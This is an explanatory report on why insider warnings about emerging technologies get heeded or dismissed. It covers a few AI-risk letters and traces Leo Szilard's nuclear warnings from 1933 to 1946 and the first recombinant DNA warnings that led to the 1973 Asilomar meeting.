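# Why insider warnings about emerging technology are dismissed or heeded

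## What is an insider warning, and what does it mean to heed one?

An insider warning is a public or private alarm about a technology from someone who helped create it or who works in its field. Physicists warned about the atomic bomb, and molecular biologists about the first experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. A software engineer warned of machines that might copy themselves, and AI researchers have warned about the systems their own field is building. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) describes scientists "raising the alarm" as a tradition that took hold after the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the bomb. Some of the people who received these warnings changed what laboratories did, while others read and argued about them but carried on as before.

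On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), his complaint concerned the speed and aim of the work. He did not accuse either company of breaking a particular rule.

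### Insiders, critics and whistleblowers

Unlike outside critics, insiders see work early, have colleagues who know them, and depend on the field they are criticising for their careers and often their money. An outside critic may still know as much as an insider and may turn out to be right more often.

The boundary between insider and outsider warnings is not sharp, because some warnings involve both groups. In the *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (1939), Einstein told President Franklin Roosevelt that he had learned of recent work on uranium from a manuscript by Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist working on chain reactions, was the insider, and Einstein lent his name. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) records that philosophers and climate scientists signed the 2023 statement on extinction from AI alongside the people who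 build AI. This report counts both as insider warnings because people from within the field started or signed them.

Whistleblowing overlaps with insider warning but is not the same. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes a 1985 definition by Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, in which members of an organisation disclose their employer's "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" to someone able to do something about them. It also includes a definition based on the release of non-public information. The typical whistleblower, then, reveals a hidden fact about an employer's conduct, such as a falsified test. An insider warning is about the technology itself and may reveal no secret. The technology can be dangerous even when everyone who builds it obeys every rule, sometimes because nobody has yet written the relevant rule.

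This difference has had legal consequences. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter claiming a "right to warn" about advanced AI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that ordinary whistleblower law covers people who report violations, and the risks these employees feared were not yet illegal. SB 53, a 2025 California law on developers of the most advanced models, protects covered employees who report either a breach of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Some insider warnings are therefore now whistleblowing under California law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the act does not clearly define which employees qualify and does not protect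 the outside firms that evaluate models.

A practical test for comparing cases is whether the warner would still object if the employer fully complied with existing rules, as Coxon presumably would have. If the warner would not, the case is whistleblowing in the ordinary sense.

### Danger, evidence and request

Any warning can be split into a claimed danger, the evidence for it and a request. Suppose an engineer who helped design a new home battery writes to the firm's directors: "These cells can catch fire in a hot garage. I kept forty of them at 45 degrees for a month and two burned. Please stop selling them in the south until we have changed the seal." The danger is a house fire, the evidence is that two of the forty cells burned, and the request is to halt sales in one region until the firm changes the seal.

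The directors can dispute any part without disputing the others. They might call forty cells too small a sample, or they might accept the result and decide that a printed caution on the box is enough.

In *A Theory of Conflict Warning as Persuasion in Foreign Policy*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) similarly divide warnings of war into claims about knowledge, relevance and action. Their action claim corresponds to the request. For a new technology, it helps to divide the knowledge claim further, into the severity of the danger and the strength of the evidence, because the danger can be grave while the evidence is thin. Careful warners sometimes admit this. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) told their fellow biologists that the concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

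PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings* has five headings: the source, the hazard and its impacts, the location, guidance on what to do, and the time. Disaster warnings can do without a separate heading for evidence because a household warned of a flood can rely on the forecaster's past record. Nobody has a record of forecasting accidents with a technology that has never had one, so a person who warns of the first accident has to give evidence too.

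A definition of an insider warning should separate the request from the danger, because the same danger can support opposite requests. Szilard feared a German atomic bomb. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* recounts how, in 1939 and 1940, he pressed physicists to withhold their findings from publication, which would slow research in Germany. The letter to Roosevelt, written in the same months about the same danger, was meant to speed up research in America.

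Some alarms lack one of the parts. *How to warn*, an article on warnings of mass violence, distinguishes signs and indications from warnings. Two burnt cells in an oven are a sign, and they become a warning only when the engineer tells someone what they mean. A warning can also state a danger without requesting anything in particular. The recipients then have to work out what heeding it would involve, and they may reach different answers.

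### How far a warning gets

Traction is the distance a warning covers, and it has four steps.

- **Attention:** people who could act, or who could press others to act, learn of the warning.
- **Endorsement:** people whose judgement carries weight agree that the danger deserves a response.
- **Action:** someone with power over the work changes what they do, for instance by halting an experiment or paying for a safety test.
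- **Lasting rule:** a law, a licence or a condition on funding keeps the change in place after the people who first agreed to it have moved on.

The battery firm's directors read the memo, the chief chemist backs it, and the firm stops southern sales for a summer. Eventually a standards body adds a heat test to its certificate.

Research on product warnings also divides the response into steps. The review *Warning research* lists them as notice, encode, comprehend and comply, but there a single person both reads the label and decides whether to obey it. With a new technology, the readers are mostly not the people who can stop anything, so other people's endorsement matters more. Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019), in *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, ask when warnings lead foreign policy-makers to pay more attention, shift their attitudes and mobilise, which are roughly the first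 three steps of the scheme used here. Technology calls for the fourth step because the danger persists. A threatened war breaks out or recedes, whereas an experiment that is possible this year will still be possible next year, and probably cheaper.

A warning can clear one step and fail at the next because each step depends on different people and requires something different of them. Attention requires the least. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and reading them committed nobody to anything. Officials are a harder audience because, as Meyer (2020) observes in *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, they constantly receive warnings, typically with a request for money, and are trained to look for the interest behind a claim. Some experts do not try to have their advice accepted, given priority and acted on. Meyer cites an epidemiologist who was content to be "heard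 and understood" during the Covid-19 pandemic.

People also often endorse a warning without acting on it, as happened in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Around 2005, some members of that community became keen to send messages into space as well as listen for them, while others feared attracting something hostile. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* describes the dispute. The writer David Brin, one of the worried, complained in 2006 that colleagues had largely ignored calls for a conference. A year later, a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted a principle that an international body should decide whether to transmit, but it never took effect. In 2015, twenty-eight scientists and business leaders signed a call for worldwide discussion before anyone sent more messages. Someone transmitted again in 2017. The worried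 side had won attention and some eminent supporters, but nobody with authority over the transmitters had agreed to anything.

The last step needs someone who can make others comply, because a voluntary halt lasts only as long as the volunteers are willing, and newcomers can ignore it. For example, the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency, made following the biologists' guidelines on recombinant DNA a condition of funding.

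The public need not take part at any step. Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Outsiders learned of this fear only many years later, but the people who could have called off the first test knew of it and took it seriously enough to want a calculation. A warning therefore gets attention when it reaches someone able to act, and the size of its audience is a poor guide to whether it has.

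### Heeded, dismissed or answered

Those able to act on a warning heed it when they respond to the danger it describes, whether or not they do what the warner wanted. If the directors print a caution on the battery's box and go on selling it, they have heeded the engineer, even though she asked them to halt sales. If they leave the southern market because it loses money, she gets the halt she requested, but they haven't heeded her. Meyer and colleagues make a related point about war, that the impact of a warning needs a finer measure than whether effective prevention followed. Whether the recipients responded to the danger and whether they granted the request are therefore separate questions in each case.

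Recipients dismiss a warning when they ignore it, ridicule it or reject it without action. A reasoned rebuttal may also let the work go ahead, but it addresses the danger or the evidence. Suppose an engineer warns that batteries caught fire in an oven test. A colleague could rebut this by repeating the test with four hundred cells, seeing no fires and finding that the first oven ran twenty degrees too hot. Saying that the engineer worries about everything would be ridicule, even if the batteries are safe.

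Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and others used calculations to rebut them. Accounts differ on how completely those calculations ruled it out. The novelist Pearl Buck recalled in 1959 that Arthur Compton, who led one of the project's laboratories, would have stopped the work if the chance had come out above roughly three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, insisted in 1976 that ignition was impossible.

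A rebuttal can also settle the physics without settling how much risk is acceptable, which physics cannot decide. In 1999, press reports suggested that a new particle collider on Long Island might destroy the Earth. The alarm came mostly from the public, so it was not an insider warning. Physicists writing for the European laboratory CERN then put the chance of one feared outcome at no more than two in a hundred million, which they called a safe bound. The physicist Adrian Kent disputed whether a risk of that size was acceptable. Kent multiplied it by a world population of about six billion to get an expected toll of 120 deaths, and argued that no authority would permit an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

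Replies to insider warnings often mix argument with scorn. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a response to the computer scientist Bill Joy, begins by accusing him of a "public show of ignorance" of earlier thinking about future technologies. Readers can fairly ask, and check, whether Joy had read that work, but the answer would not show whether the machines he feared were dangerous.

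### Four cases and four explanations

Four warnings allow a comparison across more than eighty years. All are famous, so they are hardly a random sample. The first two are the letters of 1939 and 1974 quoted earlier. The third is Joy's essay "Why the future doesn't need us", published in *Wired* in 2000. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) identified destructive self-replication as his main concern, and Markoff (2000) reported his challenge to scientists and engineers to step back from such advances. The fourth consists of two documents from 2023: the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called the pause letter here, and the one-sentence extinction statement that the Center for AI Safety released two months later.

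| Date | Warner | Technology | Danger | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 1939 | Leo Szilard, with Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, through a letter that Albert Einstein signed | Nuclear chain reactions in uranium | Extremely powerful bombs, which Germany might build | A permanent contact between the government and the physicists; a supply of uranium ore; money to speed up experiments |
| 26 July 1974 | Paul Berg and ten colleagues | Recombinant DNA: joining DNA from different sources | Gut bacteria that spread antibiotic resistance, toxins or cancer-causing genes | Voluntary deferral of two types of experiment; a federal advisory committee; an international meeting |
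| March 2000 | Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems | Advances in digital, biological and material sciences | Destructive self-replication that could threaten the human species | Relinquishment: giving up certain lines of research permanently |
| 22 March 2023 | AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, with many others (pause letter) | AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model | Mass propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control of civilisation | A public, verifiable halt to training such systems for at least six months, with a government moratorium if the laboratories would not agree |
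| 30 May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and others (extinction statement) | Advanced AI | Human extinction | That reducing the risk be "a global priority"; no specific measure |

Szilard also warned Washington a second time, in 1945, when the bomb was almost ready.

Four factors might explain why some of these warnings were heeded and others dismissed. The first is the messenger, since recipients believe people whose standing they respect and whose motives they trust. The second is specificity, since a precise danger with a limited request may be easier to act on than a general alarm. The third is timing, since a warning can come before anyone takes the technology seriously or after too many people have committed themselves to it. *Factors That Affect Response*, from the American emergency agency FEMA, includes counterparts to these three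 in ordinary disaster planning, namely the credibility of the source and the specificity and timeliness of the message. The fourth is interests, since those able to act may do so when the request serves their own aims and refuse when they would lose money, power or a lead over a rival.

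## Why did Washington act on Szilard's warning in 1939 and not in 1945?

Over more than a decade, Leo Szilard warned other physicists about nuclear weapons, then the British and American governments, and after the war the public. In 1939 he warned that Germany might build a bomb, and the American government responded by funding a little research into whether it could build one itself. After it had built one in 1945, Szilard urged restraint, but the officials in charge either refused him or never read what he had written.

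Szilard's warnings all depended on the chain reaction. A neutron, one of the two kinds of particle in an atomic nucleus, can strike a uranium nucleus and split it. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and two or three new neutrons. If on average more than one of these splits another nucleus, the number of fissions grows with each generation. If the number doubles each time, it reaches about 10²⁴ after eighty doublings, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In a bomb, eighty generations take about a millionth of a second. A reactor keeps the average at one, so it releases energy steadily.

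### The patent and the campaign for secrecy

Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in London in 1933, five years before chemists in Berlin discovered fission. He had a different nuclear process in mind and did not know which element would undergo it. He applied for a patent in 1934. In 1936 he gave it to the British Admiralty because it could stay secret only if a government office held it (Ord, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, 2022).

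Historians disagree about what Szilard wanted from the patent. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, describes it as the only way a scientist could then restrict how others used his work. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, thinks Szilard was trying to attract official interest, since security and technical staff would have to see a secret military patent. If so, the attempt failed, because no official offered to pay for the experiments.

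His fellow physicists were no more receptive. In 1935 he proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. He expected people to find this "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. They also found secrecy alien to science, and some suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent. Wellerstein sees no good reason why anyone in 1934 should have believed him. Szilard warned of a grave danger and made a clear request, but he had no experiment to support them, so a physicist who turned him away for that reason was judging the evidence fairly.

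News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939 and supplied the process he had been missing for a chain reaction. Nobody yet knew whether each fission released enough neutrons to sustain one. Szilard went to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, and suggested keeping the work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

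In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, guessing that Joliot's Paris laboratory was working on fission. He said that the New York physicists might agree to withhold their results and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission experiments but did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

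The Columbia group had by then found the same thing. German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and a few days later Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the results back. Fermi regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal *Physical Review* to wait. At the end of the month another refugee physicist, Victor Weisskopf, cabled the full scheme to Paris. Physicists would send papers to the journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what and when, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that anyone could make a bomb this way. A rival group in Washington also agreed,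 which left only the French still to agree.

Joliot replied in early April that the proposal was reasonable but came too late. He then said he would publish. His team later gave Weart and other interviewers several reasons. Joliot believed in open science. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They doubted that private manuscripts would stay private, and an inaccurate American news release had led them to think the secret was already out. They also knew of the proposal only as the project of two Central European refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written.

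On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but either number makes a chain reaction look possible. Physicists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments, and the German war office started a secret project, the outcome Szilard had set out to prevent.

Szilard got the secrecy he wanted in 1940, after he and Eugene Wigner won over Gregory Breit, a Wisconsin physicist, in long conversations. Breit joined a committee of the National Research Council that year and, on his own initiative, wrote to journal editors asking them to send him any paper on fission before printing it. He promised to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so nobody would lose credit. The editors agreed within weeks. France was collapsing, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of Berkeley's radiation laboratory, told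 Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

Some of the research the physicists withheld was important. Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that described, in effect, how to make plutonium for a bomb. George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked Fermi to withhold his measurement showing that carbon could slow neutrons in a reactor without absorbing many of them. German scientists measured carbon wrongly and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. But Ord points out that Soviet physicists published an accurate figure in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans appear not to have noticed.

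### The letter to Roosevelt

In the summer of 1939, while the secrecy campaign was stalled, Szilard turned to the American government. He asked Einstein to sign a letter to Roosevelt because, according to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, the president knew of Einstein but not of Szilard. Einstein's signature alone would not get the letter to Roosevelt, so Szilard found a friend of the president, Alexander Sachs, to deliver it in person. Sachs took it to Roosevelt in October and argued the case aloud. According to Palladium's *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021), Roosevelt quite possibly never read the letter itself.

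Roosevelt had an aide set up the Advisory Committee on Uranium under Lyman Briggs, the head of the National Bureau of Standards. In a memorandum sent with the letter, Szilard had suggested that someone act as a liaison between the government and the physicists, and implied that it should be him. The government gave the role to a veteran official and two military officers instead. The committee approved $6,000 for experiments, but the money took months to arrive. Keith Adamson, the Army's member, told Szilard that it took two wars to find out whether a weapon was any good, and that morale, not weapons, won wars.

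The government also found Szilard hard to trust. Military intelligence described him as "very pro-German" and advised against employing either him or Fermi on secret work, according to The New York Review of Books. Szilard was in fact a Jewish refugee who lived in terror of the Germans.

The committee financed experiments only to find out whether bombs or reactors were feasible in time for the war. By 1941 American scientists had concluded that reactors probably were and that bombs were probably too difficult. British research overturned that judgement. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, had calculated in 1940 that a bomb made of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form that fissions readily, would need "something like a pound or two" rather than tons. In July 1941 a British committee code-named MAUD reported that about ten kilograms would be enough and estimated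 that a plant producing ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. The American plants eventually cost more than forty times as much, but the estimate made the bomb look affordable for a government.

Briggs received the MAUD report and filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to ask why nobody had answered. He told Lawrence what the report contained, and both men lobbied Washington. They had to persuade Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research agency, and his deputy James Conant, neither of whom would accept advice that arrived unofficially. Conant later wrote that when a scientist in England had urged him to speed up fission research, he ended the conversation and forgot about it. He and Bush had some excuse, since people constantly brought them proposals that would supposedly win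 the war. But once the British findings had arrived officially, Bush took them to Roosevelt and got approval and a secret budget in one meeting.

Spending shows that Washington's later decision to fund the bomb on a large scale counted for more than its first response to Einstein's letter. Ord estimates that the United States spent about $15 million in the three years after the letter in October 1939 and $1.8 billion in the next three. The first three years account for less than 1% of the six-year total.

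Accounts of the letter's effect differ. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* repeats the usual story that it eventually led to the Manhattan Project, and Ord says Szilard did the most to get the government involved. Wellerstein told Grace that the project began with the British report. Without the letter, he thinks, some other part of the government would have formed a similar committee, and the bomb would have been built at about the same time. He admits that this is speculation, and that the committee may have kept some physicists on uranium who would otherwise have done other war work. The spending and the committee's pessimism in 1941 support Wellerstein's view. Szilard won attention and a small action in 1939, but the large action two years later had a different cause.

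Roosevelt's government heeded the 1939 warning by treating the danger as a reason to build the bomb, as Szilard had. Nobody in 1939 had to give anything up. In the 1941 meeting with Bush, Roosevelt also decided that he would set policy on any weapon himself, with advice from the vice-president, the secretary of war, the Army's chief of staff, Bush and Conant. Bush then told the atomic scientists not to discuss or suggest policy, so Szilard got the programme he had wanted but had no say in its use.

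### Bohr, Byrnes and the Franck report

By 1944 the scientists' fear of a German bomb was fading, and some of them had begun to fear an arms race with the Soviet Union. Bohr wanted Britain and America to tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it, as a first step towards international control. He had advantages that Szilard lacked in 1939: a Nobel Prize, a reputation for statesmanship and meetings with both leaders. Byers recounts in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (2002) that Roosevelt listened sympathetically and Churchill angrily rejected the idea. In September 1944 the two leaders signed a secret note that ruled out telling the Soviets. Churchill thought that Bohr "ought to be confined" (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024).

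Szilard's own position had shifted more than once. In January 1944 he wrote to Bush that the bomb might have to be used in the war before international control was possible, because otherwise the public would not grasp its power. The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians* describes the letter and an all-day conversation between the two men in March, after which Bush and Conant proposed control policies to Roosevelt. A year later Szilard had come to think that dropping the bomb on Japan would help start the race he feared.

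In March 1945 Szilard wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt arguing that the bomb's long-term effects mattered more than its use in the war, and might leave America worse off. He warned that the country's long coastline would let an enemy smuggle bombs into its cities in peacetime and set them off later. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt again, asking him to meet Szilard. Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk.

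Szilard had no connection to the new president, Harry Truman, so he got an appointment at the White House through acquaintances in Kansas City, where Truman had old associates. Truman did not see him but sent him to the South Carolina home of James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Szilard argued against using the bomb on Japan, warned of an arms race and suggested that a group of scientists advise the cabinet.

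The two men's recollections of the meeting are compatible. Byrnes wrote that Szilard's manner and his wish to take part in making policy "made an unfavorable impression", while Szilard recalled that Byrnes disagreed with his argument. In Szilard's account, Byrnes thought that having the bomb would make the Russians more manageable in Eastern Europe, and said that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Byrnes therefore took the same fact, that America alone would have the bomb, as a reason to display it. He would probably have treated a more tactful physicist more politely but still rejected the argument.

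Byrnes also sat on the Interim Committee, which Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had set up to advise on atomic policy. On 1 June the committee agreed to recommend using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Ten days later seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, including Szilard, completed a report to Stimson that opposed that recommendation. James Franck, a Nobel laureate and a refugee from Germany, chaired the group. Eugene Rabinowitch did most of the writing, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017).

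The group argued that America could not keep the underlying physics secret, so other countries might have bombs within ten years (the Soviet Union took four). Safety would then depend on an international agreement, which other nations would hardly trust America to keep if it had first used the bomb in a surprise attack on a city. The group therefore recommended first showing the bomb to the world in an uninhabited place.

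Arthur Compton, the laboratory's director, forwarded the report with a memorandum complaining that it left out two considerations on the other side. Byers thinks that the complaint was mistaken and that Compton meant to weaken the report's effect. The Interim Committee's scientific panel consisted of Compton, Fermi, Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The panel answered within days that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

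The panel rebutted the Franck group's argument rather than dismissing it. Ord describes it as working through many ideas for a demonstration and rejecting them reluctantly. But the panel mostly considered the narrower question of whether a demonstration would end the war, whereas Franck's group had wanted the government to treat the bomb as a matter of long-term policy. The officials who had already decided to use the bomb could now say that the best physicists in the project agreed with them.

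### The petition

Szilard then tried to show how many of the others disagreed. His first draft of a petition to the president opposed any use of the bomb, but he softened it to get more signatures. Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which is dated 17 July, the day after the first test explosion. They conceded that atomic attacks "may very well be an effective method of warfare", but asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms he would impose on Japan and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

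The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how the petition fared elsewhere in the project. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Army produced uranium-235, many people were willing to sign the petition until the military stopped it, arguing that it implied a usable bomb existed. Teller took a copy to Los Alamos but did not circulate it, because Oppenheimer convinced him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Most of the project's workers could not have signed anyway, because Army secrecy had kept them from knowing that they were making a bomb.

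Compton meanwhile had the Chicago scientists polled. Daniels (1945) reported the results to him that July in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*. Of the 150 people polled, 15 per cent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way the military found most effective. The largest group, 46 per cent, chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new opportunity to surrender. Another 26 per cent preferred a demonstration in America with Japanese observers present, and the remaining 13 per cent opposed military use. The poll did not specify whether a "military demonstration" could mean bombing a city. An official could therefore read it as 61 per cent in favour of some military use, while Szilard could read it as 85 per cent against an attack without warning. The sample was not random, because section chiefs chose whom to ask.

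General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Kenneth Nichols. Nichols passed it to Groves, who held it until August and then sent it to Stimson's office, where an assistant filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it before the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Ord gives a different route, through Byrnes, but the museum's account names each person who handled it.

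Quicker delivery probably would not have changed the outcome, because the Interim Committee had made its recommendation six weeks before the petition existed. Truman did publicly demand Japan's surrender in late July, in the Potsdam Declaration, and later maintained that he had given Japan due warning. But as Ord points out, the declaration did not mention a new weapon, and it repeated the demand for unconditional surrender, to which the Japanese particularly objected.

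Groves wanted Szilard punished. Earlier in the war he had tried to have Szilard locked up as a security risk, but Stimson had stopped him, as Bernstein relates in *Leo Szilard* (1987). Szilard had made things harder for himself by listing his hobby as "baiting the brass" on a security form. Groves now looked for evidence that Szilard had disclosed classified information to the British, which could have exposed him to prosecution under the Espionage Act. He wrote to Lindemann, among others, who was by then Churchill's scientific adviser and to whom Szilard had proposed secrecy in 1935. Groves found nothing he could use.

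The other signers had less protection. The archivist's notes to the petition describe two later government lists that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often record when they left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the notes, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate. The museum reports that few of the signers kept working in the weapons industry, but some of those who left had moral objections and would have left anyway.

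### Civilian control

After Hiroshima the bomb was public knowledge, and Groves no longer decided who could hear from Szilard. Congress had to choose who would run the American atomic programme, which the Army wanted to keep. Szilard campaigned for civilian control in the newspapers and in congressional offices. This time he had support from scientists from the wartime laboratories, who had begun to organise and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Leading physicists, including Bohr, Einstein, Oppenheimer and Szilard, also argued for world government in a series of essays with the message "One World or None", according to Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive Is World Government*.

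The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the programme under a civilian commission. Groves suspected that Szilard had written the act. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Power of the Individual* takes the episode as proof that one determined person can play a major role in public policy. That gives Szilard too much credit, since many others were also lobbying, but the lobbying succeeded and reached the last step of traction, a lasting rule.

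It was also limited. Palladium notes that the Act gave control to civilians, not scientists, and civilians went on to build a large arsenal. The scientists failed that same year to achieve their larger aim, international control. Zaidi and Dafoe examine that attempt in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). Relations with the Soviet Union were already deteriorating, and no congressional committee could have secured Soviet agreement.

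### Does a warner need the power to decide?

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis argue from these failures in *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, which Langosco (2022) reviews in *Linkpost*, that prestige, access, expertise and good reasoning are not enough. To affect decisions reliably, "you must yourself be the decision-maker". Their best example is Bohr, who had all four, yet Churchill still wanted him confined. Langosco is not fully persuaded, but accepts the milder claim that a warner needs a good understanding of the institutions involved.

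The events of 1939 to 1941 only partly fit the strong version. Szilard had no authority, and he got a slow committee and $6,000. The programme expanded rapidly only after Bush, who had authority, decided that it should. But Oliphant had no authority in Washington either, and his visit helped change Bush's mind. He brought a calculation that made the bomb look affordable to a government preparing for war. Someone without power could persuade a decision-maker by offering him a better way to do what he already wanted.

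Civilian control fits Burja and Lerangis's argument less well, because the scientists had no votes in Congress and still got much of what they asked for. The word "reliably" in their argument allows for an occasional success. But the scientists had changed their methods since July 1945. They were addressing an undecided legislature in public, with an organisation behind them, and backing one of two arrangements that Congress could adopt. In the petition they had addressed one man, through a chain of officers who opposed them, about a decision his advisers had already made.

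Bush held more power over the bomb's development than any other scientist, and he shared Szilard's fear of an arms race. He lobbied Stimson for international control during the war, and in September 1945 he wrote to Truman that a secret race "can lead to a very unhappy world". But his authority over the research did not extend to foreign policy, and he failed as Szilard had. His career suggests that a warner who follows Burja and Lerangis's advice must also know in advance which decision will matter.

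In a 2015 report for MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Katja Grace examined the popular story that Szilard foresaw a dangerous technology and successfully reduced the risk. MIRI's *New report* lists her main conclusions, which nobody had separately vetted. She found that Szilard's predictions were good, but that his patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. The letter to Roosevelt led to the uranium committee, but the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration. His secrecy campaign probably slowed the German project in expectation, though that project was so far behind for other reasons that the delay may not have mattered.

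Wellerstein likewise told Grace that the secrecy campaign was the most important thing Szilard did. This gives Burja and Lerangis some support, because physicists decided for themselves whether to publish, and Szilard needed only to persuade his peers. But Wellerstein also traces how they lost that control as individual self-censorship became screening by journals, then secrecy under civilian officials, and by 1943 secrecy under the Army. In 1945 the Army used this system, which Szilard had helped to start, to stop his petition at Oak Ridge.

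## Why did biologists halt their own experiments when Berg's committee asked?

In 1971, someone called Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, to warn him about an experiment he was planning, and Berg told the caller to get lost. In July 1974, a committee chaired by Berg asked molecular biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA. They complied, and seven months later an international conference met to decide what to do next.

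To make recombinant DNA, biologists cut DNA from different sources with restriction enzymes, proteins that cut it at particular points, and join the pieces with other enzymes. To get enough of a piece to study, they clone it by attaching it to a vector, which is DNA that a living cell will copy, and putting both into a bacterium that then multiplies. The vector is often a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the bacterium's chromosome, and the bacterium is usually *Escherichia coli*, or *E. coli*. In a day, one bacterium can become 100 billion, each carrying a copy of the piece.

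### The warning Berg received

Berg planned to study how genes work in mammals by using SV40, a monkey virus, to carry bacterial genes into mammalian cells. He and Janet Mertz, a graduate student, also planned to put SV40's genes into *E. coli*, so that the bacteria would copy them. SV40 caused tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. If the altered bacteria escaped and survived in people, they might spread cancer from one person to the next.

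In June 1971 Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. Her instructor, a 31-year-old microbiologist named Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the state of such research a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (Fredrickson, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). In recordings for the Science History Institute's podcast *Science, Interrupted* (2025), Berg remembers finding the criticism outrageous, and Mertz remembers him asking who "this kook" was.

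Berg then asked colleagues and friends, including lawyers and philosophers, and they doubted the plan too. Nobody had hard data showing that it was dangerous, but he could not convince himself that it carried no risk. He would have accepted the risk for himself, but he did not think he was entitled to accept it for the people who worked around him, and by early 1972 he had postponed the step with *E. coli*.

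Pollack was much junior to Berg and had no evidence that the bacteria would harm anyone. But Berg could check the objection with people he trusted, and he could address it by dropping one step and continuing with the rest. This was mainly a loss for Mertz, who thought it was a good project and felt that the decision was for someone more senior to make.

Berg asked Pollack to help him organise a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses. About a hundred scientists attended it in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They found no evidence that any known virus had caused cancer in humans, even among the several million people who had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40. They disagreed about how much risk to accept. Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in return for controlling cancer. James Watson, who had helped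 discover the structure of DNA, answered that the people who died might have no connection with the research.

### From one laboratory to the whole field

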